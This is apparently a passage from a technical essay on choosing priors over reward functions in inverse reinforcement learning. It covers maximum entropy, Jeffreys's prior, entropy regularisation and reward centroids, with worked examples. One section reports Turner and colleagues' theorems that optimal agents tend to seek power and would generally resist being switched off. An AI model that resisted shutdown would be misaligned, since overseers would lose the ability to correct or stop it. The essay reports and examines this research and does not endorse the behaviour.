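- For the uniform prior on Δ, note that the slope of σ is p(1 − p), so p² equals p minus the slope. Over a range from −L to L, the average slope is the total rise divided by 2L. The probability of a repeat is therefore 1 − (σ(L) − σ(−L))/L, which is 0.90 for L = 10.
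- For Jeffreys's prior, write p as sin²θ, which makes θ uniform between 0 and π/2. The average of sin⁴θ is 3/8, so the probability is 0.75.
- For the uniform prior on p, the average of p² is 1/3, so the probability is 0.67.

| Prior | Prior probability that the person picks one option over 95% of the time | Probability of A after one choice of A | Probability of A after ten choices of A | Average Δ after ten choices of A |
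|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on Δ from −10 to 10 | 71% | 0.90 | 0.986 | 6.3 |
| Jeffreys's prior | 29% | 0.75 | 0.955 | 4.3 |
| Uniform on p | 10% | 0.67 | 0.917 | 2.9 |

The repeat probability also depends on the choice of ±10 as the limits. Under the uniform prior on Δ, it is 0.54 with limits of ±1 and 0.99 with limits of ±100.

If the person sometimes picks B, more data will settle the disagreement between the three priors. After 75 choices of A in 100, they predict another A with probability 0.750, 0.748 and 0.745. For the tied directions, unlike Δ, data never change the prior odds.

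But if the person always picks A, the observer learns only that Δ is large. Different priors soon lead to similar predictions but still give different estimates of Δ. Under the uniform prior, widening the limits from ±10 to ±20 raises the average Δ after ten choices of A from 6.3 to 11.4. A helper weighing this person's preference against someone else's preference of 5 units would side with this person under the uniform prior on Δ, but against them under Jeffreys's.

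### Matching an average is not the same as fitting the data

Now suppose the person picks A on 75 of 100 occasions. The direct way to estimate Δ is to solve σ(Δ) = 0.75, which gives Δ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

The sensor method would instead look for a distribution P over Δ that stays as close as possible to the reference distribution u while making the average of σ(Δ) equal to 0.75. In general, the constraint is

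E[F(r)] = M,

where F is the forward model. This average is a sum of probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers, so it is linear in P even when F is a curve. The earlier derivation therefore still works, with F(r) in place of Ar:

P(r) = u(r) exp(−λF(r)) / Z.

Relative entropy has a single peak over the distributions that satisfy a linear constraint, so only one P solves the problem. But P still has to be turned into an estimate, and the sensor method can use the average current for this only because its forward model is linear. When F is curved, F(E[r]) and E[F(r)] differ.

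With u uniform from −10 to 10, the constraint gives λ = −1.40 and an average Δ of 3.03. Someone with that Δ would pick A 95 per cent of the time, but the person we watched picked it 75 per cent of the time. If u instead ranges from −20 to 20, the average Δ is 5.5 and the predicted rate is 99.6 per cent. The direct estimate of Δ is ln 3 for both ranges.

P meets the constraint by mixing people with strong and opposite tastes. It puts 58 per cent of its probability on values of Δ at which the person picks A more than 95 per cent of the time, and 15 per cent on values at which the person picks B that often. The data rule out both kinds of person. Averaging σ(Δ) over P would avoid the wrong estimate, since by construction it gives a probability of 0.75 that the next choice is A. But P then gives a probability of 0.70 that the next two choices are both A, when it should be about 0.56. If the next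 choice is A, updating P by Bayes' rule raises the probability of another A to 0.94.

The result is even stranger if the person picks A 50 times out of 100. σ(Δ) already averages 0.5 under the uniform u, so λ is zero and P equals u. After 100 observations of someone close to indifferent, the method still gives a 71 per cent probability that they have a very strong preference. Bayes' rule with the same prior would place Δ within about 0.4 of zero. It also does well when the person picks A 75 times, giving an average Δ of 1.11 with a standard deviation of 0.23.

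Maximum-entropy IRL avoids this mistake because it maximises the entropy of a distribution over choices. Here there are only two choices, so the constraint fixes their probabilities at 0.75 and 0.25, and the multiplier is ln 3. The mistake comes from applying the same kind of constraint to a distribution over rewards.

That constraint is sometimes correct. Suppose we watch 100 people make one choice each, and 75 pick A. The frequency is now evidence about the average of σ(Δ) across the population. Some of these people may love A and others may love B, so we can't conclude that everyone has a Δ of ln 3. *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning* (2011) cites a theorem that supports maximum entropy here. If we draw many values independently from u and learn the average of some function of them, Bayes' rule gives each value a distribution that approaches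 the maximum-entropy one as the number of draws grows. The theorem does not apply to one person choosing 100 times, because the 100 choices all come from a single draw of Δ.

### Using a sample average as an expected value

In *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, Uffink (1996) uses "constraint rule" for any method of turning data into constraints. The usual rule, which the sensor method follows, sets expected values equal to observed averages. Other rules can lead to very different probabilities. Uffink argues that Jaynes's defence of the usual rule is unsatisfactory, and that whether maximum entropy conflicts with Bayes' rule depends crucially on the choice of constraint rule.

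The physicist Ariel Caticha defends maximum entropy but agrees that people misuse the rule. In *Entropic Inference*, Caticha (2012) writes, "Sample averages are experimental data. Expected values are not experimental data." The data alone don't determine which average to use, since anyone who knows a list of numbers also knows their squares and cubes, and could constrain the averages of those instead. We need a reason to think that a particular average is relevant. If we have one, Caticha recommends leaving the average's value open, deriving the family of maximum-entropy distributions, and using Bayes' rule to estimate the multiplier.

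For the binary choice, the family consists of the distributions with P(A) = σ(Δ), and Δ is the multiplier. If the observed frequency is f after n choices, the most probable Δ satisfies

σ(Δ) = f + (1/n) × (the slope of the log prior at Δ).

With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance 1, the slope is −Δ. If A is chosen three times out of four, the solution is Δ = 0.51, which predicts A with probability 0.62 rather than 0.75. If A is chosen 75 times out of 100, the prediction is 0.74. So the usual rule is a good approximation when the sample is large and the average is relevant. Caticha points out that Jaynes left out the term containing the prior and concluded that the rule was always justified. Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, likewise object to treating averages from finite samples as exact, and look for a way to include the uncertainty in those averages.

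### The Friedman–Shimony objection

In 1971, Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony argued that maximum entropy conflicts with probability theory even if we somehow learn an expected value exactly. Their argument was about the energy of a physical system, but it applies equally to the commuter with routes of 20, 30 and 40 minutes.

Learning that this commuter's trips average 25 minutes lowered the probability of the 30-minute route from one third to 0.268. Learning that they average 35 minutes would lower it by the same amount. Every average except exactly 30 lowers it, and an average of 30 leaves it at one third. But the rules of probability require our present probability to equal the expected value of our probability after we learn the average. One third was therefore too high to begin with, unless we were already certain that the average would be 30. In the physical version, the same argument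 implies that someone who knows nothing about a system must be certain that its temperature is infinite.

In *Comments on the Paper "Jaynes's Maximum Entropy Prescription and Probability Theory"*, Tribus and Motroni denied any inconsistency. They held that "the expected value is 30" and "I have no reason to favour any route" lead to the same distribution because they mean the same thing. In *Replies to Tribus and Motroni and to Gage and Hestenes*, Friedman (1973) answered that someone who makes the first statement has enough evidence to fix the average, while someone who makes the second has none. Gage and Hestenes had argued that the uniform distribution already implies an average of 30. Friedman replied that this is only our present estimate, and we can hold it without being certain we will never revise it. In *Comment on the Interpretation of Inductive Probabilities*, Shimony (1973) rejected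 another defence, by Hobson.

Friedman also doubted that any finite amount of evidence could determine an expected value exactly. Learning only a range doesn't help, because the probability of the middle route still never rises. If the range includes 30 minutes, maximum entropy gives the uniform distribution. Otherwise, it gives the distribution for the end of the range closer to 30.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 1986 that maximum entropy agrees with Bayes' rule when the prior is uniform and each constraint gives some event a probability of zero or one. Learning that the person picked A on Tuesday is such a constraint. The two methods do not always agree when the constraints are on averages, and Seidenfeld extended Friedman and Shimony's objection to cover methods that use relative entropy.

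Caticha argues that the paradox comes from confusing two states of knowledge. If we don't know the average time but know that it is the relevant quantity, the possible distributions are all of the form exp(θ × minutes), and the probability of the middle route really is below one third. If we don't even know that time is relevant, we have no constraint to apply. Caticha illustrates this with a three-sided die. Averaging over the unknown mean score biases us against the face with two spots, but if we first relabel the faces, the same argument biases us against a different face. Someone who knew nothing about the die would have no reason to prefer one set of labels.

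This removes the contradiction, but it makes the method less useful to someone who starts with only a record of choices, because they must already know which average matters and what it matters for. How often a person picked A is clearly relevant to the probability that the same person will pick A again, but it doesn't follow that we should use that frequency to constrain the average of σ(Δ) over our beliefs about Δ.

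### Penalising a single estimate

We can avoid distributions over rewards by searching for a single list of rewards x that fits the data and has high entropy. The usual method is to minimise

½‖F(x) − y‖² + αR(x),

where y is the data, R(x) is a penalty that is smaller when the entropy is higher, and α is the weight on the penalty. If F is linear, both terms are bowl-shaped and so is their sum. A search that keeps going downhill will then find the best answer. If F is curved, the first term need not be bowl-shaped, and the sum can have several low points.

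For example, suppose B has a known reward of 8, A has an unknown positive reward x, and our starting guess is x = 1. The person picks A 75 per cent of the time, and we minimise

100(σ(x − 8) − 0.75)² + x log x − x + 1.

The second part is the relative-entropy penalty for departing from 1. The best answer is x = 8.84, where the total is 11.7 and the predicted frequency is 0.70. But the total has another low point at x = 1.18, where it is 56.1 and the predicted frequency is 0.001. A search that starts from our guess will stop there, because σ is so flat in that region that a small change in x hardly improves the fit.

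The squared error causes this trap. If we instead measure the fit by the log probability of the observed choices, the total is bowl-shaped for any single choice of this kind. With planning, however, the problem can return. Suppose that picking A lets the person take the better of two prizes, with rewards x₁ and x₂, and that B is worth 3. If the person picks A 75 per cent of the time, the better prize must be worth 3 + ln 3, or 4.10. With a starting guess of 1 for each prize, two answers tie for the smallest penalty: (4.10, 1) and (1, 4.10). Under their average, (2.55, 2.55), A is worth only 2.55 and the person would pick it 39 per cent of the time. The average of two answers that fit therefore may not fit, whereas with a linear forward model it always does.

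The mathematicians Heinz Engl and Gerhard Landl proved results on the stability, convergence and speed of convergence of entropy-penalised solutions to linear problems. They applied these results to recovering fluorescence lifetimes from the delays between a substance's absorbing and emitting light. Their proof uses a change of variables that turns the entropy penalty into more familiar regularisation in a Hilbert space, where we can measure distance by sums or integrals of squares (Benning and Burger, 2017, *Modern Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems*). This change makes even a linear forward model nonlinear. Engl and Landl (1996) then extended the approach to forward models that were nonlinear from the start, in *Maximum entropy regularization of nonlinear ill-posed problems*.

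*Regularization of Ill-Posed Problems with Non-Negative Solutions* (Clason, Kaltenbacher and Resmerita, 2018) sets out the assumptions. The unknown must be non-negative, and some answer with finite entropy must reproduce the noiseless data. As the noise bound δ shrinks to zero, α must also shrink to zero, but more slowly than δ². In the linear case, Engl and Landl also require the set of permitted answers to be compact in measure. Under these assumptions, the estimates converge to the answer with the greatest entropy among those that fit the noiseless data.

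Clason and colleagues explain that the existence and convergence results also hold for a nonlinear F if F is weakly continuous and the set of permitted answers is weakly closed. These conditions are technical because the theory allows the unknown to be a whole function. A choice model with finitely many non-negative rewards, each within fixed limits, meets them if its choice probabilities vary continuously with the rewards.

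The theorem is useful, but it concerns the lowest point of the total, which a search that stops at x = 1.18 hasn't found. In the two-prize example, two answers tie for the smallest penalty, so the estimates have no single answer to converge to.

Guaranteeing a speed takes a further assumption, called a source condition. In the linear case with a starting guess x₀, it requires the true answer x† to satisfy

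log(x†/x₀) = Aᵀw

for some w. This means that the true answer must itself have the exponential form of a maximum-entropy solution. If w is small enough and α shrinks in proportion to δ, the error is at most proportional to √δ, so cutting the noise to a quarter halves the guaranteed error.

For a nonlinear F, the slope of F at the true answer replaces A. The slope of σ is 0.19 at Δ = ln 3 and 0.000045 at Δ = 10, so w would have to be about 4,000 times as large at Δ = 10 for the same log(x†/x₀). The speed guarantee is therefore hardest to get when someone's choices are nearly certain, and a flat prior on Δ gives most of its weight to such cases.

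In *Penalized Estimators for Nonlinear Inverse Problems*, Loubes and Ludeña study penalties more generally and find that estimates converge as fast for nonlinear problems as for linear ones, but only near a good initial guess. One of their conditions, which ensures a single solution near the guess, limits how far the forward model can depart from a straight line. Applied to σ with an initial guess of Δ = 0, it requires the slope to stay above half its value at zero. This holds for Δ between −1.76 and 1.76, where the person picks each option at least 15 per cent of the time. One choice never has two solutions anyway, because σ always rises, but the calculation shows roughly how narrow the nearly linear region is.

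### Taking logarithms

For a soft-optimal agent whose whole policy we know, the curvature disappears. In the binary choice, log(p/(1 − p)) = Δ. In a longer task, rearranging the tie formula gives

log π(a | s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s).

The left-hand side is known and the right-hand side is linear in the unknown rewards r and values V, so the problem has the sensor form M = A·J, where M lists the logs of the action probabilities and J lists the rewards and values. With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 equations and 40 unknowns. The Boltzmann-rational model also gives linear equations if we know α. An optimal agent with no random slips does not give linear equations, because we learn only which action is best from its choices.

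Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank*, use this linear system for rewards that change over time. Among the rewards that fit, they look for a sequence that changes as few times as possible, and they give an algorithm that finds it exactly in reasonable time. They also look for rewards that need as few features as possible. Logarithms make such searches much easier, but they don't determine which preference to use, and Shehab and colleagues note that there is generally no consensus on how to choose among the rewards that fit.

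In the linear system, the average of two rewards that fit the behaviour also fits it. For example, averaging the retiree's rewards for ν = 10 in town and ν = 10 in the country gives ν = 5 in both places and the same behaviour.

We can also apply the Gaussian version of maximum entropy to the retiree's rewards, as for brain currents. This selects the rewards with the smallest sum of squares: 0.60 for staying in the country, −0.36 for travelling to town, 0.09 for staying in town and −0.33 for travelling back. They reproduce his behaviour exactly. Once his friend starts driving him home each evening, these rewards predict that he will go to town on 28 per cent of days, whereas the rewards with ν = 0 predict 20 per cent.

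The analogy with sensors is still incomplete because rewards can be negative and have no fixed total, so the usual entropy penalty doesn't suit them. The Gaussian reference allows negative values, but we lose the physical limits that helped maximum entropy outperform the minimum-norm solution.

Taking logarithms also doesn't make the observer's other beliefs linear in Δ. Suppose we constrain the average Δ to be ln 3, again starting from a uniform distribution between −10 and 10. Someone with the average Δ would now pick A 75 per cent of the time, as we want. But the distribution is still almost flat, and averaging σ(Δ) over it gives A a probability of only 0.58. The earlier constraint got this average right but not the prediction from the average Δ.

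The most practical obstacle is that we see only a sample of actions, not the policy. Suppose an agent takes some action 1 per cent of the time, and we watch it choose 100 times. There is a 37 per cent chance that we never see the action, and then our estimate of its log probability is minus infinity. If we see it once, the estimate is −4.6, which is correct, and if we see it three times, the estimate is −3.5. The standard error of the estimate is about 1, compared with 0.1 for an action that the agent takes half the time.

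Taking logarithms moves the nonlinearity from the forward model to the noise. To deal with this, Shehab and colleagues loosen the equations to allow for errors in the estimated policy, and give guarantees that hold with high probability. Another option is to go back to the likelihood of the observed choices. This can handle an action we never saw, but the likelihood again depends on the rewards through σ.

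## Is any prior over reward functions neutral?

If two reward functions predict the same behaviour, no amount of observation changes their relative odds from those in the prior. We would therefore like to choose a prior without prejudging what the agent values. Ramachandran and Amir use maximum entropy to justify treating rewards as independent and identically distributed. For a completely agnostic observer, this distribution is uniform from −Rₘₐₓ to Rₘₐₓ, where Rₘₐₓ is the largest reward the model allows.

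Independence follows from maximising entropy because the joint entropy of several quantities is at most the sum of their separate entropies, and equals that sum only when they are independent. Independence is still a substantial assumption, since it means that learning that a driver hates one stretch of motorway gives us no information about the next. Ramachandran and Amir themselves used a prior that links neighbouring states when they modelled adventure games.

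### Choosing a range

A uniform distribution from −L to L has an entropy of log 2L, which is 0.69 for L = 1, 3.0 for L = 10 and 5.3 for L = 100. The entropy grows without limit as L increases, so no distribution over all real numbers has the greatest entropy unless we add a constraint.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest that an observer who doesn't want to choose Rₘₐₓ try P(R) = 1 for every reward function. This prior is improper, meaning its total is infinite. Data can sometimes turn an improper prior into a proper posterior, but they can't here, because adding the same number to every state's reward doesn't affect any choice in a discounted task with no fixed end. The likelihood is therefore constant along a line of infinite length, and the posterior's total is infinite too. Lazzati and Metelli reject the flat prior for essentially this reason.

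So we have to fix something about the rewards, and the prior depends on what we fix. Suppose we have learned that the two-road commuter's reward is exactly 2 higher for the back road than for the motorway, and we want to know whether the back road would also beat a new road with a known reward of 2 or 3. The table gives the answers for three maximum-entropy priors with the same variance.

| What we fix about each reward | Maximum-entropy prior | Back road worth more than 2 | Back road worth more than 3 |
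|---|---|---|---|
| A range of −3 to 3 | Uniform | 25% | 0% |
| A mean of 0 and a variance of 3 | Gaussian | 21% | 5% |
| An average size of 1.22 | Laplace | 19% | 4% |

These differences are modest, but the width of the range can matter much more. Ramachandran and Amir estimate the posterior with a random walk through possible reward functions, and prove that the walk converges quickly under the uniform prior if Rₘₐₓ shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They say this is not really a restriction, since we can rescale the rewards afterwards.

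However, rescaling afterwards does not undo the effect of small rewards on the likelihood. With 1,000 states, Rₘₐₓ = 1/1,000, a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 1, the long-run values of two actions can differ by at most 0.02, so an agent choosing between them would pick the better one at most 50.5 per cent of the time. An observer who adopted this range would therefore assume that the agent behaves almost at random.

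### More options, more probability

Suppose a traveller can take a bus to a museum, or take a train to a junction and go on to a beach or some hills. Only the destination matters, and the traveller always picks the best one. We know nothing about the traveller's tastes, so we give the three destinations independent uniform rewards. Each is equally likely to be the best, and two of them are reached by taking the train, so the traveller takes the train with probability 2/3.

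A policy also specifies what the traveller would do at the junction, even if they never go there. Four policies are deterministic, meaning each always takes the same action in a given state.

| Policy | When it is optimal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Train, then beach | The beach is best | 1/3 |
| Train, then hills | The hills are best | 1/3 |
| Bus, but beach if ever at the junction | The museum is best and the beach second | 1/6 |
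| Bus, but hills if ever at the junction | The museum is best and the hills second | 1/6 |

The Gaussian and Laplace priors give the same probabilities, because the result depends only on the rewards being independent and having the same continuous distribution. If the junction led to ten destinations, the train would be best with probability 10/11. Random mistakes by the traveller weaken the effect. A Boltzmann-rational traveller with α = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1 takes the train with probability 0.57, which rises towards 2/3 as the range of rewards widens.

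Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define a state's power as the highest return an agent can achieve from it, averaged over reward functions, with the state's own reward left out and the result rescaled for the discount factor. With independent uniform rewards between 0 and 1, which they call the maximum-entropy distribution, the museum has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw, and the junction has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

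Their main theorems don't rely on the uniform distribution. If a reward function makes the bus best, swapping the rewards of the museum and the beach makes the train best. This pairs each reward function that makes the bus best with a different one that makes the train best, so the train is at least as good as the bus in at least half of the arrangements of any given set of rewards. For three different rewards, the train is best in four of the six arrangements.

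In the game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it best not to die immediately, since a live player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally resist being switched off if they could. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the argument to many decision-makers that are not optimal.

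"Most" here means most arrangements, counting each one equally. Turner and colleagues point out that some arrangements may be likelier than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The count also depends on how we list the states. Suppose we list the museum's paintings and sculptures as separate destinations, each with an independent reward. There are now two destinations on each side, and the probability of taking the train falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although neither the museum nor the traveller has changed.

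### Giving every policy equal weight

Lazzati and Metelli argue that an observer who knows nothing about the agent should regard all deterministic policies as equally likely. They consider it a bias to bet on the train when we know nothing about a traveller's tastes, though that bet may be reasonable.

Their proof that the uniform prior fails this test uses a problem with the same structure as the traveller's. Someone can stay at home, with reward h, or move to a second place, with reward m. Once there, they stay for good and choose between two activities, with rewards a and b. All four rewards are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The policy of staying at home, but choosing the first activity if ever in the second place, is optimal when

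h ≥ (1 − γ)m + γa and a ≥ b.

For a given a, the second condition holds with probability (1 + a)/2, and the first with probability (1 − γa)/2, because m averages zero. Multiplying these and averaging over a gives

(1 − γ/3)/4.

The prior gives one of the four policies a probability of 1/4 when γ = 0, 0.175 when γ = 0.9, and 1/6 as γ approaches 1. Lazzati and Metelli calculate the last case, which is enough to show that the prior does not treat the policies equally. The other values show that the imbalance comes from looking ahead, since all four policies are equally probable when only the next reward matters (γ = 0).

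Ramachandran and Amir's rewards depend only on the state, which can make the imbalance more extreme. Suppose there are two places, and each day someone can stay where they are or switch to the other. If the places have different rewards, the best policy is to go to the better one and stay there. Switching every day is optimal only if the rewards are exactly equal, which has probability zero under any continuous prior. A prior that gives this policy any weight must therefore assign positive probability to exact indifference, which is hardly a neutral assumption about tastes.

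Lazzati and Metelli avoid this problem by letting the reward depend on the action as well. For an agent that chooses optimally, they write

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a),

where V is the long-run value of each state, and A is zero for the agent's action and zero or less for the others. Their prior is uniform over all rewards for which V and A stay within certain limits. If the limits on V were the same for every policy, some policies would still correspond to a larger volume of rewards than others. The volume is proportional to the determinant of I − γP, where P is the table of transition probabilities under the policy. They adjust the limits on V to cancel this factor.

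In the stay-or-move problem with γ = 0.9, the determinant is 0.01 for someone who stays at home and 0.1 for someone who moves. To balance the volumes, the prior allows long-run values of up to 10 times a constant for someone who stays, but only 3.2 times that constant for someone who moves. So it treats the policies equally by allowing more extreme values for someone who stays.

The prior also depends on the transition probabilities and the discount factor. If the council built a new road, our beliefs about a driver's tastes would change even though we had learned nothing about the driver. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that this may seem odd, but reply that they use the prior as weights for averaging over the rewards that fit the behaviour, and don't assume the driver's rewards come from it. They use this average as a compromise between picking any reward that fits and preparing for the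 worst one. This is a reasonable way to make a decision, but it means giving up the claim that the prior describes what an ignorant observer should believe.

They also prove a result that favours the ordinary uniform prior. If we also don't know the transition probabilities and consider all of them equally likely, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal on average. In the traveller's case, if we don't know whether the train or the bus goes to the junction, each is best with probability 1/2. The result does not hold for soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational agents.

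For soft-optimal agents, equal weight has a narrower meaning. In a single choice between two options, the rewards that produce a given policy form a line along which the difference Δ between the two rewards is constant. Lazzati and Metelli's prior makes these lines equally long. But because it is uniform over the whole region, for this choice it is the flat prior on Δ again, with different limits, and is not uniform in the probability of choosing an option. If neither option has a probability below 1 per cent, Δ is uniform between −4.6 and 4.6. The prior probability that the agent picks one of the two options more than 95 per cent of the time is then 36 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if choice probabilities were uniform between 0.01 and 0.99.

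### An average reward that repeats the behaviour

Lazzati and Metelli use their priors to calculate the reward centroid, the average of the rewards that fit the behaviour. Planning with this average minimises the expected loss. The centroids have simple formulas after rescaling, but those for Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal agents assume that the agent visits every state.

| Model of the agent | Reward centroid |
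|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the agent's action and 0 for the others in visited states; 1 divided by the number of actions in unvisited states |
| Boltzmann-rational | log(π(a \| s) / π(a* \| s)), where a* is the most probable action |
| Soft-optimal | log π(a \| s) |

The soft-optimal result follows from the tie formula. Under the prior, ν can be as far above zero as below it, so it averages zero and only log π remains. For the retiree, log π is the reward in the first column of the earlier table.

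This result comes from the symmetric limits on ν. The equal treatment of policies plays no part in it, because the other policies drop out once we know the agent's policy. If we let ν for the town range from 0 to 20 instead of from −10 to 10, the centroid becomes the reward with ν = 10 in town. Both centroids fit the retiree's habits, but as we saw, they lead to very different predictions once his friend starts driving him home.

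Symmetry about zero does not determine which prior is neutral either. A Gaussian prior with mean zero and equal variances is also symmetric, but its average is the earlier set of rewards with the smallest sum of squares, which gives a third prediction.

The Boltzmann-rational centroid is more troubling, because it gives the agent's favourite action in each state a reward of zero and every other action a reward of zero or less. Always taking the old favourite is therefore optimal, even if the transition probabilities or the discount factor change. Lazzati and Metelli prove this, and show that the same holds for optimal agents that visit every state. A planner using these rewards gains nothing by departing from the agent's old behaviour, which defeats the purpose of inferring them. If we treat the motorway as the same action after the government abolishes its toll, the centroid predicts that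 our commuter will still take the back road 88 per cent of the time.

Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that, for soft-optimal agents, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine warned in 2017 that using log π as a reward could cause errors in new environments. Fu, Luo and Levine made further assumptions to get a reward that transferred better.

Estimating the centroids doesn't take much data. Suppose an optimal agent visits 20 states, and each appears in at least a tenth of the recorded trajectories. If the trajectories are long enough, 60 of them give the exact centroid with 95 per cent probability. So few are enough because we only need to learn which states the agent visits and what it does in them.

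Lazzati and Metelli illustrated their method on a 10-by-10 grid, where an agent could move in four directions or stay put. In the new environment, each directional action moved the agent the opposite way. They also changed the starting point and discount factor, and in some runs put certain squares off limits. They compared the centroid's policy with a policy that copied the original agent's pattern of visits and actions as closely as possible. The two were similar, and the main difference was that the copying policy gave more weight to squares the original agent had visited often, while the centroid treated all visited squares alike.

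In one simulation, the original agent moved right for a few squares and then stopped. It might have wanted to reach the square where it stopped, or it might have liked taking the action that moved it right. In the reversed grid, these motives would lead to opposite actions in the squares before that one. The centroid rewards the original action in each square, even though that action now leads away from the stopping square. The simulations compared the centroid with copied behaviour, so they don't show which policy the original agent would have wanted.

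The equal weighting can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose someone in a room can press either of two buttons, and neither lets them leave. Lazzati and Metelli's prior makes each button equally likely to be the better one. Now suppose the second button opens a door to another room, where the person will stay for good. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, with γ close to 1 and both limits set to 1, the old prior gives a probability of 0.60 that leaving is best. Doubling the limit on A raises that probability to 2/3. We could calculate a new prior for the new environment, but then we would have two neutral priors for the same person's tastes.

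### Entropy needs a reference distribution

The entropy of a continuous quantity, −∫ p log p, depends on the scale we use. If we replace x by y = g(x), where g always rises or always falls, the entropy changes by the average of log |g′(x)|. This average can differ between distributions, so the distribution with the greatest entropy on one scale may not have the greatest entropy on another.

Suppose we know only that a commuter would pay between £1 and £100 to save an hour. A uniform distribution over that amount implies a 91 per cent chance that they would pay more than £10. But we could describe the same preference as the time they would give up to save a pound, which is between 0.01 and 1 hour. A uniform distribution over that time implies a 9 per cent chance that they would pay more than £10 to save an hour. Both distributions have maximum entropy, even though they imply very different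 probabilities for the same preference.

Relative entropy avoids the inconsistency, because the reference distribution u changes along with p when we change scale. But maximising it with no data returns u, so we need a neutral reference distribution to get a neutral prior.

Jaynes proposed in 1968 that we should find the prior by symmetry. We look for changes to the problem that would leave us equally ignorant, and require the prior to stay the same under them. For example, if we would know just as little about the value of an hour in dollars as in pounds, multiplying the value by a constant should not change the form of the prior. The resulting prior is uniform in the logarithm of the value. It gives a 50 per cent chance that the commuter would pay more than £10, and we get the same answer whether we start from pounds per hour or hours per pound.

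This is a good answer when the symmetry is convincing, but rewards pose two difficulties. First, we know that a toll road differs from a river road, so we have no reason to treat them as interchangeable. Second, if we have no reason to prefer one tied reward to another, the prior should stay the same when we add any function to ν. Only a flat distribution over an infinite range meets this condition, and it is improper. So symmetry cannot give us a proper prior over tied rewards, which is where the prior matters most.

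Jeffreys's prior, which we applied earlier to the difference Δ between two rewards, doesn't rely on such symmetries. If we apply the same rule to the two rewards separately, the Fisher information becomes a table,

p(1 − p) × [1, −1; −1, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of this table's determinant, which is zero for every pair of rewards because choices depend only on the difference. The rule therefore gives no prior over the two rewards. The same happens in any model with tied directions, since moving along one doesn't change the probability of any observation.

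In 1979, José-Miguel Bernardo proposed choosing the prior under which we expect to learn the most from many repetitions of an experiment. He called such priors reference priors, which are unrelated to the reference distribution u. For a single well-behaved quantity such as Δ, his method gives Jeffreys's prior. For a whole reward function, the data depend on the reward function only through the policy π, so the amount we expect to learn is the same whatever we believe about ν given π. Bernardo's method can therefore help us choose a prior over policies, but not a way to divide the weight among the tied rewards.

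### Which description should be neutral?

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, start with the policy instead of the reward. They find it more natural to state a belief about how close a person's behaviour is to optimal than to assume a formula for the person's mistakes. Their method uses the data to estimate the policy. For each value of ε, it then finds all the reward functions under which the policy's total reward is less than ε below the best achievable. Finally, it averages over ε, using a prior that may favour small values.

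We still have to choose how to spread the weight within each set of reward functions. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a measure they call arbitrary, such as counting each reward function equally when there are finitely many. Suppose a commuter always takes the back road, and the candidates are the toll-hater, the river-lover and someone who is indifferent. Taking the back road is optimal for all three, so each gets a weight of 1/3. If we list two versions of the toll-hater, one who dislikes paying and one who dislikes queuing at the booth, the toll-haters' combined weight rises to 1/2. Equal weighting also makes the indifferent commuter a serious candidate again.

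Another approach is to state separate neutral priors for rewards and policies. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) centres its reward prior on zero, since this seems safer than assuming that unreachable states contain incentives, and its policy prior on equal probabilities for all actions. These priors can conflict. A soft-optimal traveller with zero reward everywhere values the junction at log 2, because of the bonus for having a choice, and the museum at zero, so the traveller takes the train with probability 2/3 rather than the 1/2 on which the policy prior is centred.

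We could instead treat all tied rewards as one. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, do this when searching for rewards that explain a set of demonstrations. They take an observed trajectory τ, sample some alternatives τ′ of the same length from the same starting state, and calculate

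ρ = exp(R(τ)) / (exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))),

where R(τ) is the total reward along the trajectory. If the commuter took the back road and the motorway is the only alternative, both the toll-hater and the river-lover have ρ = 0.88, while the indifferent commuter has ρ = 0.5. Potential shaping cancels out too, if the trajectories are long enough.

Testing a reward function takes a lot of computation, because it requires finding the best policy for that function. Balakrishnan and colleagues save time by assuming that reward functions with similar values of ρ fit the data about equally well. Merging tied rewards works well for this purpose, and they don't present it as a prior over what the agent values. If we used it as one, we would have to separate the toll-hater from the river-lover before we could predict what happens when the toll disappears, and the merged description gives us no way to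 divide the weight between them.

So perhaps we should merge rewards only if they lead to the same behaviour in every situation we care about. For the commuter, we would need two numbers, the probabilities of taking the back road with and without the toll. The toll-hater becomes (0.88, 0.27) and the river-lover becomes (0.88, 0.88). With no other constraints, the maximum-entropy prior makes every pair of probabilities equally likely. This treats both situations evenly, but it also makes the two numbers independent. Whatever we saw on ten thousand mornings with the toll, we would still give the back road a probability of 0.5 once the toll was gone.

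To learn about the new situation from the old one, we need a prior that links them. Suppose we know that each minute of driving costs the commuter 0.1 units, and that the commuter neither enjoys tolls nor dislikes rivers. We also assume that these tastes will stay the same, and treat every way of dividing the back road's appeal between the toll and the river as equally likely. If the commuter took the back road on 88 per cent of mornings with the toll, we predict 60 per cent without it. If the commuter took it on half of mornings, we predict 38 per cent. A different prior over the division could move the first prediction to anywhere between 27 and 88 per cent, and the second to anywhere between 27 and 50 per cent. Those limits come from what we know about tolls, rivers and driving time, and maximum entropy could not have supplied them.

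## Do least-informative priors recover rewards better than informed ones?

In most relevant experiments, informed priors recover rewards better than least-informative ones. But the researchers usually built the test problems themselves and chose an informed prior that suited those problems. They rarely tested an informed prior that was wrong.

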